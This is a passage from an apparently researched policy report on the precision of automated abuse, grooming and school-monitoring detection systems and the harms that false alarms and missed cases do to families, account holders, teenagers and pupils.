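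A precision of 87% is far higher than the error rates of the academic classifiers would predict for a real platform. If one conversation in 10,000 involves grooming, the system that Vogt and colleagues tested would have a precision of 0.4%. Yubo may have a much higher base rate, since people use it to meet strangers, and it may combine text with other signals. It may also set a high threshold and flag only the most blatant cases. Moderators who review its flags may make some of the same mistakes, which would inflate the measured precision.

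Yubo's figures are consistent with a higher threshold. Between 2023 and 2024, its error ratio fell from 20% to 13%, and the number of grooming cases it identified fell from 6,780 to 3,742. A stricter threshold would produce both changes, but so would a better classifier on a platform where grooming had become rarer. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a sensitivity figure, which neither Yubo nor any of the other companies gave. If every case in 2024 began with an automatic flag, Yubo's system raised about 4,300 flags, of which about 560 were wrong.

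The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation to which all five companies send their reports, received 7,691 grooming reports concerning the EU in 2022, 32,303 in 2023 and 106,069 in 2024. Over the same period, its total reports concerning the EU fell from 1.5 million to 0.95 million, so the share about grooming rose from 0.5% to 11%.

This fourteenfold increase may have causes other than a rise in grooming. Companies may have looked harder, and the REPORT Act, a 2024 American law, began requiring them to report the enticement of children. Users' own reports can also reach NCMEC through the companies. The Commission does not give the share of these reports that proved correct. With this many more reports, the precision of grooming detection matters to far more people than it did in 2022.

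The fall in reports suggests that scanning is also missing abuse. Reports from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 1,015,000 in 2022 to 344,000 in 2024, and NCMEC attributes part of the worldwide drop to services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped scanning. If the abuse continued at the same rate, hundreds of thousands of files that would once have led to a report now lead to none. Better classifiers cannot recover those cases, because the companies no longer see the messages.

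### Reports that turned out not to be crimes

The error rate is different among the reports that police receive. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and judged 99,375 of them, or 48%, not to be criminally relevant. Opponents of scanning often cite a figure of about 80% from the Swiss federal police.

These figures do not necessarily contradict Meta's 0.12%, even though Meta's services supply a large part of the reports. In Czechia, Instagram and Facebook accounted for 16,318 of the 22,580 reports in 2024. A report that is not criminal is not necessarily a false positive, because American companies report what they consider a violation under their own rules and American law. A picture can match a hash perfectly and still be legal to possess in the country that receives the report. Sweden told the Commission that not all the reports it receives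 reflect crimes under Swedish law, and that several reports can concern the same user.

The distinction matters less to the person reported, because the police receive their name either way. Every such report also takes the police time to read. Denmark opened 2,474 cases from 7,556 reports in 2022 and 2,097 cases from 10,918 reports in 2024, a drop from 33 cases per 100 reports to 19. Some cases combine several reports, so this drop does not measure precision, but more reports have not led to more investigations there.

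A scanner can correctly flag an abuse image and still lead to a report against an innocent person. *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Wilde, 2026) reports that in 2024, prosecutors specialising in CSAM in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany, declined to open about 2,300 investigations because the people referred to them had done nothing wrong. Somebody had hijacked their social media accounts and posted abuse material, which the scanners flagged. A prosecutor had to read each referral before dropping it. Thirteen prosecutors do this work, and in 2025 they completed about 14,800 investigations, or more than 1,100 each.

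All 2,300 referrals would count as successes in a company's error ratio, since the images did show abuse. Google's reviewers, for example, check whether a file is CSAM, not who uploaded it. Better image recognition would not have prevented these referrals, though better detection of hijacked accounts might have.

### Can anyone measure the errors on unknown material?

Wilde, a researcher at the Charité hospital in Berlin, argues that the EU is trying to solve two different problems with one law. Searching everyone instead of suspects lowers the base rate and produces many false alarms, but better models, higher thresholds and more reviewers can reduce them. When the search is for unknown material, nobody can establish the error rate beforehand, and she thinks nothing can reduce this defect. Hash matching can be tested beforehand because analysts have already confirmed what is on the list,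 but there can be no confirmed answers for material that no one has seen.

She supports this with work by the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing on unseen species. A sample of butterflies can show roughly how likely the next one is to belong to a species not yet caught, but not what that species looks like. Even that estimate assumes the population stays the same, whereas offenders try to avoid detection.

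Wilde also describes tests in which prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia ran research classifiers on seized material. The classifiers had false positive rates of 5% to 7% and flagged babies in nappies and flowers. The prosecutors had tuned them to miss as little as possible, which makes sense when searching a suspect's hard drive. At a 5% rate, a year of Microsoft's traffic would produce 480 million false alarms, so that setting would be unusable for scanning everyone's messages.

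Her argument is partly right, but it treats all error rates alike. A company can measure false positives without a set of confirmed new abuse images, because it needs only harmless images, and almost everything its users send is harmless. It can run the classifier on ordinary traffic, have people check the flagged images and count the mistakes. If 123 million harmless images produced no false positives, the company could be about 95% confident that the false positive rate was below one in 41 million, the level required in the earlier example. Microsoft processes that many items in about five days.

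Such a test is hard to run before a law permits scanning because it requires running the classifier on private messages. Public posts or files from volunteers could stand in for them, but people do not post in public what they send in private. A company could therefore estimate the false positive rate roughly in advance, but would need a trial on real messages for a reliable figure. The obstacle is practical and legal, whereas Wilde maintains that such a test is impossible in principle.

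Wilde's case is much stronger for missed images. Counting them directly would mean searching the files the classifier did not flag. At Microsoft's share, reviewers would look at about 370,000 private files for each abusive one, or 37 million to find a hundred. A less laborious method is to train the classifier on images confirmed before a certain date and test it on images that analysts first confirmed afterwards. The test images would be new to the classifier, so Wilde goes too far when she rules out any set of known answers to test against. But the test would include only images that somebody found by other means, and the classifier might do worse on images that nobody has found.

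The comparison with unseen species is also weaker than it seems, because a classifier can assess a photograph it has not seen before if it resembles earlier examples in relevant ways. The danger is that new cases will come to resemble the old ones less, as seems to have happened when the police around Bristol rebuilt their models on different data. Images made with generative AI could cause such a change. NCMEC's reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024.

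These objections do not undermine Wilde's practical proposal that the law should treat the two kinds of detection separately and require a credible validation plan before anyone deploys a search for unknown material. The Commission's draft already sets stricter conditions for more intrusive searches, such as shorter orders for grooming. But it applies one standard of reliability to known images, new images and grooming, and none of its stricter conditions depends on whether anyone can measure the errors. Grooming detection most needs a validation plan, because researchers have tested the classifiers mainly on chats with adults who posed as children.

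She is also sceptical about some of the numbers for known material. Independent researchers have to test PhotoDNA on substitutes for the real database, and she found no published method behind an often quoted rate of one false match in a trillion, which is twenty times lower than the rate the Commission cites. Chance matches would be extremely rare at either rate, so the dispute matters more for the public's ability to check hash matching than for its safety.

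### Whether scanning is proportionate

The exemption's legal test is proportionality, meaning whether the benefit for children justifies the intrusion into everyone's messages. The European Commission found the data "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" but concluded that "there are no indications that the derogation is not proportionate". This is weak reassurance, because the companies did not say whether they had used the least intrusive methods available or assessed the effects on data protection. Digitale Gesellschaft has cited the same passage against scanning.

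The Commission also wrote that no numerical standard, such as a minimum number of children rescued, would be appropriate, given what abuse does to a child. That is reasonable, but it is still necessary to know how many children scanning helps. The Commission says that the available data show thousands of identified victims. Member states listed 22,473 identified children for 2024, of whom 19,344 were in Germany, where the count includes cases unrelated to the internet. Austria counted only children identified through NCMEC's reports and found six from 18,276 reports. Sweden identified 118 children from 23,834 reports. Each identified child may have escaped years of abuse. Scanning also takes images out of circulation, which spares victims further harm but does not add to these totals. It is unclear from these figures whether the true benefit is closer to Austria's ratio or much larger.

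Just before the ambassadors met on 2 December, nearly 600 cybersecurity and privacy scientists published an open letter urging the EU to abandon its plans for indiscriminate scanning (Breyer, 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, argued that mass surveillance without suspicion remains unlawful even if companies carry it out voluntarily. He would allow searches only of individual suspects, on a judge's order and for known material, with protection for lawyers' communications. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in Parliament, expects the courts to strike down any law that permits mass surveillance.

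Child protection groups fear that abuse will go undetected. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images online, told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk unless negotiators reached agreement "without delay", according to *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026). The charity has argued that matching known images is effective, already in use and compatible with privacy. A coalition of children's rights advocates wants a permanent legal basis for voluntary detection of every form of abuse, including grooming. Detecting grooming might protect a child before she sends an image, whereas a search for images can succeed only once one exists.

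Some governments and the Commission add that uncertainty about the law discourages companies from looking for abuse. According to the German cable, Spain's representative cited more than 1,000 child abuse videos that Spanish organisations had found on TikTok. The videos are evidence that platforms miss a great deal, but they are weaker evidence for scanning private messages, since outside organisations could presumably find them only because they were public.

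False matches for known images are so rare that base rates are a poor argument against scanning everyone's messages for them. Opponents have to rely instead on privacy, hijacked accounts and the risk that companies will later search for other things. Base rates are a strong argument against scanning for new images and grooming, and supporters have only one company's ratio to counter it. The Internet Watch Foundation's claim about known images doesn't apply to grooming, although the governments that want the full scope would allow scanning for both under the same permission.

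Better evidence may come too late for the talks. According to Alexandersson, from 1 February 2027 companies that scan under the new exemption must publish their hits, error rates and false positives, and the Commission's evaluation is due in February 2028. The Commission issued a standard form for such figures in November 2024, but none of the five companies used it for that year's report. They said it had arrived too late.

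## What happens to people who are wrongly flagged

Published error ratios count wrong flags but not their effects on the people flagged. Those effects range from a notice on a screen to a police search of everything a person has stored online. Missed cases also have victims, and some of the children whom agencies or platforms overlook later die.

### A child protection investigation that finds nothing

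An American investigation usually begins with a caseworker at the front door, often unannounced. The caseworker looks around the home, asks the parents about things like drinking, money and discipline, and talks to each child alone, sometimes at school before the parents know. The caseworker may also check a child for bruises and call doctors, teachers or relatives, who then learn that the family is under suspicion. The investigation often takes a month or two. Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey (2025), in *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being*, note that an investigation carries an implicit threat that the child will be removed, which can cause stress and distrust of institutions.

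An estimated 37.4% of American children are the subject of a child protective services investigation before they turn 18, based on federal records from 2003 to 2014. The share is 53.0% for Black children, about 28% for white children and 10.2% for Asian and Pacific Islander children. The researchers combined the chances of a first investigation at each age instead of following children from birth, so the figures may be off if practice has changed since. *Contact with Child Protective Services is pervasive but unequally distributed* (Edwards, Wakefield and colleagues, 2021) found extremely high rates in almost all of the 20 most populous counties, so a few harsh agencies do not explain the national figures.

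Most of these families never receive a finding of maltreatment. HHS, the US health department, counted about 3.1 million children who received a response from child protection services in fiscal year 2023, and agencies identified 546,159 of them, or 18%, as victims. The other 82% include some children whose families got an "alternative response", in which caseworkers typically offer help without ruling on whether maltreatment happened. The share of full investigations that find no maltreatment is therefore probably a little below 82%.

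Some investigations that end without a finding involve real maltreatment. In Los Angeles, investigators had not substantiated the allegation for most of the children who later died. But even if one in four of the 2.55 million American children without a finding had suffered maltreatment that nobody could prove, the families of about 1.9 million children would still have been wrongly suspected in a single year. A wrong report can also affect a family after the investigation ends, because models such as Allegheny's count past reports and may give the family a higher score the next time.

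### Does an investigation help the child?

Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey compared children whose reports fell just above and just below a threshold. Reports above it are investigated by default, as high-scoring reports are in Allegheny County. The two groups are nearly alike, so a later difference between them is probably an effect of the investigation. In the two months after the report, the children just above the threshold had fewer injuries and more preventive care. The effects were similar for boys and girls and across races and ages, and they seemed to come from the investigation, not from removal or a parent's arrest. Preventive care should have fallen too if recorded injuries fell only because frightened parents kept their children away from doctors.

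This is the best evidence that investigations protect children, including some whose families the agency would have cleared. But a parent was also more likely to go to jail, which the researchers take as a sign that investigators uncover crime in the home. The result applies only to children near the threshold and only over two months. It doesn't show that investigating a family with a very low score would help.

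Older evidence is less encouraging. A 2010 study of 595 children compared those whose families had been investigated when they were between four and eight with those whose families had not. The researchers found no difference in family functioning, poverty or the other risk factors they measured, except that mothers in the investigated households had more depressive symptoms. Overlawyered's *Child abuse investigations* (2010) reports that an editorial in the same journal suggested relying more on nurses. The families were not randomly assigned, and the researchers' adjustments may not have removed every difference between them. The study also measured risk factors rather than injuries, and an investigation could stop a child's injuries for two months while leaving the household as poor and isolated as before.

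Removal is much rarer, and about 6% of American children enter foster care by 18. The strongest studies of its effects use cases from agencies that assign each one to the next investigator in rotation. Some investigators are stricter than others, so whether a child is removed depends partly on which investigator they get. In Illinois, children on the margin of removal tended to do better at home, especially older ones. Among those investigated between the ages of five and fifteen, removal increased delinquency and arrests and reduced how much they worked as adults. The Illinois researcher urged caution in interpreting these estimates because they were so large.

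*Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains* (Gross and Baron, 2021) used the same approach in Michigan and found the opposite. Foster care made children safer and improved their schooling. The gains appeared after the children had left care, when most were back with their parents, and Gross and Baron think the parents' improvements were an important reason. Foster care may therefore help children when it is short and their parents use the time to change, and harm them otherwise. Both studies cover children whose cases investigators could reasonably disagree about. Neither measures what removal does to a child who was never in danger, but it is hard to see how such a child could benefit.

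### The father and the doctor's photos

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom the New York Times identified only as Mark, photographed his toddler's genitals for a doctor. Gizmodo reported that his wife uploaded the photos to the doctor's message system and that antibiotics cleared up the problem. The photos had also gone from his phone to Google's servers, and two days later Google disabled his account for "harmful content". He appealed, and Google refused without explaining why.

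Google had also reported him to NCMEC, which passed the report to the police. According to a New York Times passage quoted on Slashdot, an investigator then served warrants for everything in the account: searches, location history, messages, documents, photos and videos. Mark learned of this only in December, when the police sent him a letter with copies of the warrants. The police had concluded that "no crime occurred", according to The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father*.

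Google still would not restore the account. Its spokeswoman said the company followed US law in defining abuse material, according to PhoneArena's *Man cleared by cops after taking medical photo of his kid*. Mark lost his phone plan and more than ten years of emails, contacts and pictures, including those of his son's first years. A second father had almost the same experience. Pixel Envy's blog post *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices* reports that neither father got his account back, though one retrieved some data that Google had given to the police.

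Hash matching could not have recognised a photo taken that week, so a classifier must have flagged it. Google's human moderators then looked at the images and made the same mistake because they had the same evidence, a picture of a naked child with nothing to explain it. The police had far more evidence and reached the right conclusion, but only after seeing everything the man had stored.

A flag can also correctly identify an abuse image but wrongly implicate the account holder. The developer Mark Russo uploaded a widely used AI training dataset to Google Drive without knowing that it contained abuse images, and 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that he could not get into his accounts for months. He had reported the dataset to a child safety organisation, which led to its removal. The 2,300 investigations that German prosecutors declined because hackers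 had hijacked the accounts were also mistakes of this kind.

### The Meta bans of 2025

From the spring of 2025, users around the world complained that Meta had mistakenly banned them from Instagram and Facebook, often for alleged child sexual exploitation. More than 500 contacted the BBC, and more than 36,000 people had signed a petition by the time the BBC published *Angry, confused and worried about police*. By July 2026, the petition had more than 60,000 signatures. People could sign without having lost an account, and some who had lost one were accused of something other than child sexual exploitation, so the petition does not measure how many people Meta wrongly accused of it.

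Meta's own total does not measure wrongful removals either. In July 2025 the company said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children. If 99% of those removals were right, 6,350 were wrong. If 90% were right, 63,500 were wrong. The complaints are compatible with both figures, so we cannot tell from them whether the system was careful or reckless.

Appeals achieved little in individual cases. Meta banned a former teacher from London, whom the BBC called Ryan, in May. He appealed for a month, and the BBC understands that a human moderator then checked the case and confirmed the ban. At the end of July Meta restored his account and apologised, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked about him. He was afraid that the police would come to his door. ABC7 News' *More Facebook, Instagram accounts falsely linked to predatory behavior restored*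 reported that a mother's appeal for an account full of cycling and ski racing videos failed within half an hour. A flag could also affect other people's accounts. Boston 25 News' *50K users say Meta wrongly shut down their Facebook, Instagram accounts* reported that Tara Hanover lost her own accounts and those of her regional magazine because of a flag on her teenage daughter's account.

Meta acknowledged that it had wrongly banned some Facebook Groups, but denied a wider problem. Its standard reply was that it acts on accounts that break its rules and that people can appeal. But it restored many accounts after journalists asked about them, sometimes within hours. These restorations suggest that the ordinary appeal had not involved a careful review, but they don't show how many of the remaining bans were mistakes, because journalists pick the most convincing cases.

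The bans continued into 2026. *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'* (Knowles, 2026) describes four cases around Chicago, including a mother who could no longer reach the support group for her daughter's diabetes. In New York, hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth group, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She got them back only after the New York Times intervened, according to *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026).

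In March 2026 Meta announced that AI would make more of these decisions and handle more of the appeals. It says the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and catch 10% more violations. If so, they reduce both kinds of error, but Meta has not published how many mistakes its staff make, so the number the tools make is also unknown. In *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, Ströbele Romero (2026) asked Meta how an appeal could work if the same automated system judged it, and got no answer.

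### Courts and appeal bodies in 2026

Someone whom Meta accuses of child exploitation has fewer ways to appeal than someone it accuses of almost anything else, because the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has no power to hear such appeals. When the Board took its first case about a permanent ban in 2026, many of the more than 750 public comments it received came from people who said Meta had banned them over child exploitation content they had never posted. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) upheld the ban in that case, on a man who had threatened a journalist, but criticised the lack of a penalty for severe violations between ordinary strikes and a permanent ban. It suggested a long temporary suspension where there are mitigating factors.

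The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give clear and specific reasons for a ban and lets users take disputes to independent bodies. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, of which more than 5,000 fell within its scope. The platforms sent it the relevant content in fewer than 150 cases, and it disagreed with the ban in 35% of those (*Transparency Report*, 2026). If a platform sends nothing, the centre rules in the user's favour by default, but its decisions do not bind the platform. It does not handle disputes about child abuse material.

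People who are wrongly banned can also go to court. A German appeal court ruled in March 2026 that a platform must prove it had an important reason for banning someone permanently, in OLG München's *Mangels Anhörung unwirksame Löschung von Beiträgen in sozialen Netzwerken* (2026). It ordered the platform to restore an account disabled in September 2022. In July the appeal court in Frankfurt acted much faster and barred Meta from keeping an influencer's account closed in Germany during the dispute, because she could lose followers permanently, according to LHR's *OLG Frankfurt* (2026), written by the law firm that represented her. Neither case concerned child exploitation. The Munich reasoning ought to help someone falsely accused of it, although the court stressed that a platform may always delete criminal content.

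American users have less protection. In October 2026, a federal appeals court rejected a Canadian news site's claim over its cancelled Facebook account. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*, the judges held that Section 230, the law that shields platforms from many lawsuits, protected Meta because it was acting as a publisher.

### Teenagers and their own pictures

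In many countries the law defines abuse material by the age of the person in the picture, so a 16-year-old who sends her boyfriend a nude photo of herself can be both victim and offender. Maryland's highest court ruled in 2019 that a 16-year-old girl had distributed child pornography by sending two friends a video of herself in a consensual sexual act. A company would count a scanner's flag on such an image as technically correct, so error rates leave out the harm to the teenager.

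In England and Wales, children aged 10 to 17 made up about half (52%) of the alleged offenders in the child sexual abuse crimes that police recorded in 2022. That figure covers every kind of offence, including rape, so it doesn't measure how many teenagers shared pictures willingly. Police there can record that pursuing a child over such a picture is not in the public interest, but the record remains, and they may in some circumstances disclose it to an employer years later. In 2021, Germany raised the minimum sentence for sharing or possessing abuse images of children under 14 to a year in prison, so prosecutors could no longer drop minor cases, such as those of parents and teachers who had saved a picture to warn others. The German parliament lowered the minimum again in 2024, partly because so many cases involved teenagers.

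It is less clear whether monitoring stops young people from asking for help. The closest good evidence is a survey of girls under 18 at family planning clinics in Wisconsin, published in 2002. In it, 59% said they would stop or delay some or all of their sexual health care if the clinic had to tell their parents they were seeking contraceptives. Only 1% said they would stop having sex. The survey measured what the girls intended to do, not what they did, and a scan that flags one message in thousands is less certain to expose a girl than a letter to her parents. But a boy who is being threatened with a nude photo he sent has to admit sending it before anyone can help him, and he has more reason to keep quiet if he thinks the photo makes him a suspect. A pupil whose school flags what she writes about sex or self-harm faces a similar choice.

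### What missed cases cost

Abuse and neglect killed an estimated 2,000 American children in fiscal year 2023, according to the Administration for Children and Families' *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025). The following year, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), agencies received 4.365 million referrals and screened in 47.1% of them, dismissing about 2.3 million without an investigation. Most of the children in those dismissed referrals were presumably safe, but a few were not, like the screened-out children in Allegheny who later died or were critically injured.

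English inquiries show how such dismissals happen. In March 2023 a school in Surrey reported bruises on the face of ten-year-old Sara Sharif. The council closed the case within days, and that August her father and stepmother murdered her. Relatives and friends of Star Hobson, a toddler in Bradford, reported their fears to social workers several times in 2020. The social workers dismissed the calls as malicious, and her mother's partner killed her that September. Discounting repeated calls, as Allegheny did when it dropped its re-referral model, is a sensible precaution against false alarms, but in Star's case it led social workers to ignore accurate warnings.

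An inquiry into a child's death is done in hindsight, so every warning seems obvious. It leaves out the families with the same bruises and angry relatives where nothing was wrong. Inquiries are good at finding checks that would have taken little effort, such as reading a family's history or asking a second person, but they can't show how many more families an agency should investigate.

National figures have not settled this either. NCCPR, which campaigns against unnecessary removals, reports in *Latest federal data show significant decline in child abuse fatalities* (2026) that known deaths fell by 12% between 2022 and 2024 while entries into foster care fell by about 6%, which suggests that removing fewer children does not lead to more deaths. Cohen, in *Child Maltreatment 2024*, replies that the state-by-state data reflect changes in policy and problems with reporting, not fewer deaths.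 Since states differ in which deaths they count, a two-year change is weak evidence for either side.

Undetected grooming can end in murder. In 2014 a man murdered 14-year-old Breck Bednar after befriending him through online games. Two months earlier, Breck's mother had phoned Surrey Police and named the man, whom another boy had accused of rape in 2011, but the police failed to follow up her warning. One missed offender can also have many victims. Police estimated that Alexander McCartney, jailed for life in Northern Ireland in 2024, had abused about 3,500 children online. One of them, a 12-year-old American girl, had killed herself. Counting a missed groomer as one missed message can therefore understate the harm by a factor of hundreds.

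Platforms rarely learn about the cases they miss, but investigators can create test cases. In New Mexico, state investigators set up a profile of a fictitious 13-year-old girl, which abusers "simply inundated with images and targeted solicitations", according to NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026). In March 2026, a jury found Meta liable for leaving children vulnerable to predators and awarded $375 million, and in August a court ordered it to pay another $567 million, according to Digital Journal's *Meta ordered to pay US state $567 mn* (2026). The fake profile is direct evidence that Meta's systems were letting such approaches through, but one profile is not enough to estimate their sensitivity, the share of such approaches they detect.

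The court also ordered Meta to permanently remove users involved in child sexual exploitation after a single violation, Techpoint Africa reported. Meta's rules already allowed this, but the order makes it harder to adopt the temporary suspension that the Oversight Board had suggested two months earlier. A remedy for missed cases may therefore make false alarms more harmful to people who are wrongly flagged.

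### Ranking the responses

The table lists five responses to a flag, starting with the one that usually costs a wrongly flagged person least.

| Response | What a wrongly flagged person loses | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning on screen | A moment's attention, perhaps some embarrassment | There is little to undo |
| Contact limit | Some contacts, often without knowing why | Yes, completely, if someone notices the mistake |
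| Account ban | Messages, photos, customers, sometimes a reputation | Yes, until the company deletes the data; lost income and followers may not return |
| Family visit | Privacy, and weeks of fear of losing the children | No, though the agency can close the case and erase the record |
| Police report | Privacy, possibly a job and friends | No, though the police can clear the person |

The order of severity can vary from case to case. The San Francisco father lost more from the ban than from the police investigation, which cleared him, and Google never gave anything back. A ban is the easiest of the three harsher responses to reverse, because the company only has to switch the account back on, but in the 2025 cases this often happened only after a journalist got involved. A family visit can't be undone, but it is the only one of the five responses with good evidence that it benefits children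 near the threshold. Erasing the record afterwards has a drawback too, because it hides the family's history, as it did in Illinois.

The more a response harms people who are wrongly flagged, the more precise a flag must be to justify it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that acting on a real case does 1,000 units of good whatever the response, and that a false alarm does 1 unit of harm for a warning, 10 for a contact limit, 100 for a ban, 500 for a family visit and 2,000 for a police report. By the same rule that sets a threshold, a flag then needs a precision above 0.1% for a warning, 1% for a contact limit, 9% for a ban, 33% for a visit and 67% for a police report. The grooming classifier that Vogt and colleagues tested had a precision of about 0.4% at a low base rate, which would justify only a warning.

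## Monitoring of pupils' school accounts in the United States

Many American schools give pupils a laptop and an account for email and documents, then buy software that searches the emails and documents for signs of suicide, violence or bullying. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) cites a Center for Democracy and Technology survey in which nine in ten secondary school teachers reported that their schools monitored pupils online. A wrong flag usually leads to an awkward talk with a counsellor, but sometimes the police get involved.

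### How an alert reaches an adult

O'Daffer and colleagues examined the websites of 14 companies in 2024. Twelve offered monitoring at any hour and in any place, and five monitored at least some activity on pupils' own computers and phones. Ten reported using AI to flag pupils' activity. Only six mentioned having a team of people check the alerts, and four gave each pupil a "wellness" or "risk" score.

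About 1,500 school districts use Gaggle to monitor some six million pupils. Bryan and Lurye (2025), in *Why does my boyfriend hit me?*, describe how it works. An algorithm scans what pupils search for or write on a school device, or on their own device when they log in to a school account. It sends a screenshot of anything worrying to Gaggle's reviewers, who alert the school if they think the problem may be serious. If the danger seems imminent, Gaggle phones school officials, and in rare cases where nobody answers it may ask the police to check on the pupil. (O'Daffer and colleagues list Gaggle among the companies without human reviewers, perhaps because its website did not mention them.)

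GoGuardian sells a similar product, Beacon, which sorts alerts into five categories of suicide and self-harm and four of threats and violence. The most urgent suicide category is "active planning". Districts often rely on the local police to check on a pupil after hours, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. A false alarm can therefore lead to a talk with a counsellor during the school day but a police visit to the pupil's home at night.

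A third product, Lightspeed Alert, can prompt staff to act within minutes. A pupil in West Palm Beach, Florida, learned while reporting for her school newspaper that two other pupils had typed something threatening about a teacher and then deleted it. She told the Associated Press that staff took them away about five minutes later.

### What the Lawrence records showed

Companies rarely disclose how many of their alerts are false, so outsiders depend on schools that keep their own records. The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, kept such records, and the Associated Press obtained them through a public records request. Lurye (2025) reports in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* that Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework. Precision was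 a little over a third, even though Gaggle's reviewers are supposed to remove harmless cases before alerting the school.

One of those alerts flagged pupils in a photography class for having nude pictures. The pictures had automatically disappeared from their Google Drives, so only pupils who had kept copies elsewhere could show that the alert was wrong. Another pupil, Natasha Torkzaban, triggered an alert by editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alarms. Nobody has reported whether the new settings miss more pupils in danger.

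A precision of a third is high compared with most of the systems in earlier sections, mainly because the officials counted any genuine concern. Distress is common among teenagers, and in a 2019 survey 18.8% of American high school students said they had seriously considered suicide. Imminent danger is much rarer. Lawrence officials say Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If 60 of them fell within the ten months, they would make up about 5% of the alerts.

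For suicide itself the share would be far smaller. In Vancouver, Washington, nearly 2,200 pupils, about 10% of the district, were the subject of a Gaggle alert in the year to October 2024. At the rate of 0.01% a year used earlier for the general population, a district of 22,000 pupils would expect about two suicides. Even if Gaggle had flagged both of those pupils, only one flagged pupil in 1,100 would have been about to die by suicide. (Some alerts concerned violence or other matters, so the share among suicide alerts would be somewhat higher.)

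Districts also seem to use very different thresholds for alerts. Officers in Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 pupils, reported nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. That is roughly one alert a year for every 800 pupils, whereas Vancouver flagged one pupil in ten, though Polk's officers may have received only the most serious alerts. The Polk alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalisation cases, about one for every seven alerts, under a Florida law that lets the authorities require a mental health evaluation. Some of those evaluations may have saved a child's life, but Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, says that a very high number of children remember them as traumatic and damaging.

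### Jokes, arrests and lawsuits

This software has as much trouble judging jokes as grooming classifiers do. In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans, she wrote that on Thursday they would "kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest and 20 days at an alternative school.

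Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished the incident had been "a teachable moment". But a Tennessee law passed that year requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. This leaves little time for the easiest second check, having a teacher who knows the girl ask her what she meant.

In Marana, Arizona, a pupil at home before school hours used his school laptop to draft an email to a teacher about a bad grade. He typed and deleted several jokes, including one that threatened a shooting unless his grade improved, which he read aloud to his mother. He never sent the email. The principal phoned his mother within the hour, according to the digital rights group EFF. The school suspended him for 10 days and later extended this to 45, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported, citing the family's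 complaint in federal court. The case was still pending in September 2026. Joshua Dunn, writing in Education Next (*Public Schools’ Eye of Sauron*), thinks the boy has a strong case because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that schools have very limited power to punish what pupils say off campus.

Current and former pupils in Lawrence sued their district in August 2025, alleging that the monitoring amounts to illegal searches and violates their right to free speech. The district had meanwhile replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, without a school board vote, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* (2025). When student journalists asked for records about the switch, the district wanted to charge them almost $13,000.

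Federal judge Kathryn Vratil ruled in April 2026 that the district had broken the state's open records law. In June she found that it had not acted in good faith and called its response "drawn out, hollow and perplexing" (Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students*). In July she set the pupils' legal fees and costs at about $113,000. She has not decided whether the monitoring itself is lawful, and a jury trial is due to start on 4 January 2027. ManagedMethods is also on O'Daffer and colleagues' list of companies without human reviewers. If the list is correct, Lawrence may now get more false alarms than before, but no new figures are public.

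### Whose writing gets flagged

Pupils who own a laptop can keep private matters off the school's device. O'Daffer and colleagues suggest that pupils who have only the school's device, often from poorer families, are monitored more heavily. Scanning more of a pupil's activity produces more false alarms, even if the software's error rate is the same for every pupil. In a study of data from the monitoring company Bark, described below, a typical pupil produced about 2,300 emails, documents, searches and other recorded activities. If the software wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless activities, that pupil has a 2.3% chance of at least one false alarm. A pupil who does five times as much on the school's device has an 11% chance.

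Even a correct alert can harm LGBTQ pupils by revealing their sexuality or gender identity, and precision does not measure this harm. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that a self-harm alert had revealed a pupil's sexuality or gender identity to an unsupportive family. Most staff who responded to surveys had found Gaggle helpful, but the board voted in 2023 to stop using it. According to the Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, the Center for Democracy and Technology has also found that monitoring led to unwanted disclosures about pupils' sexuality.

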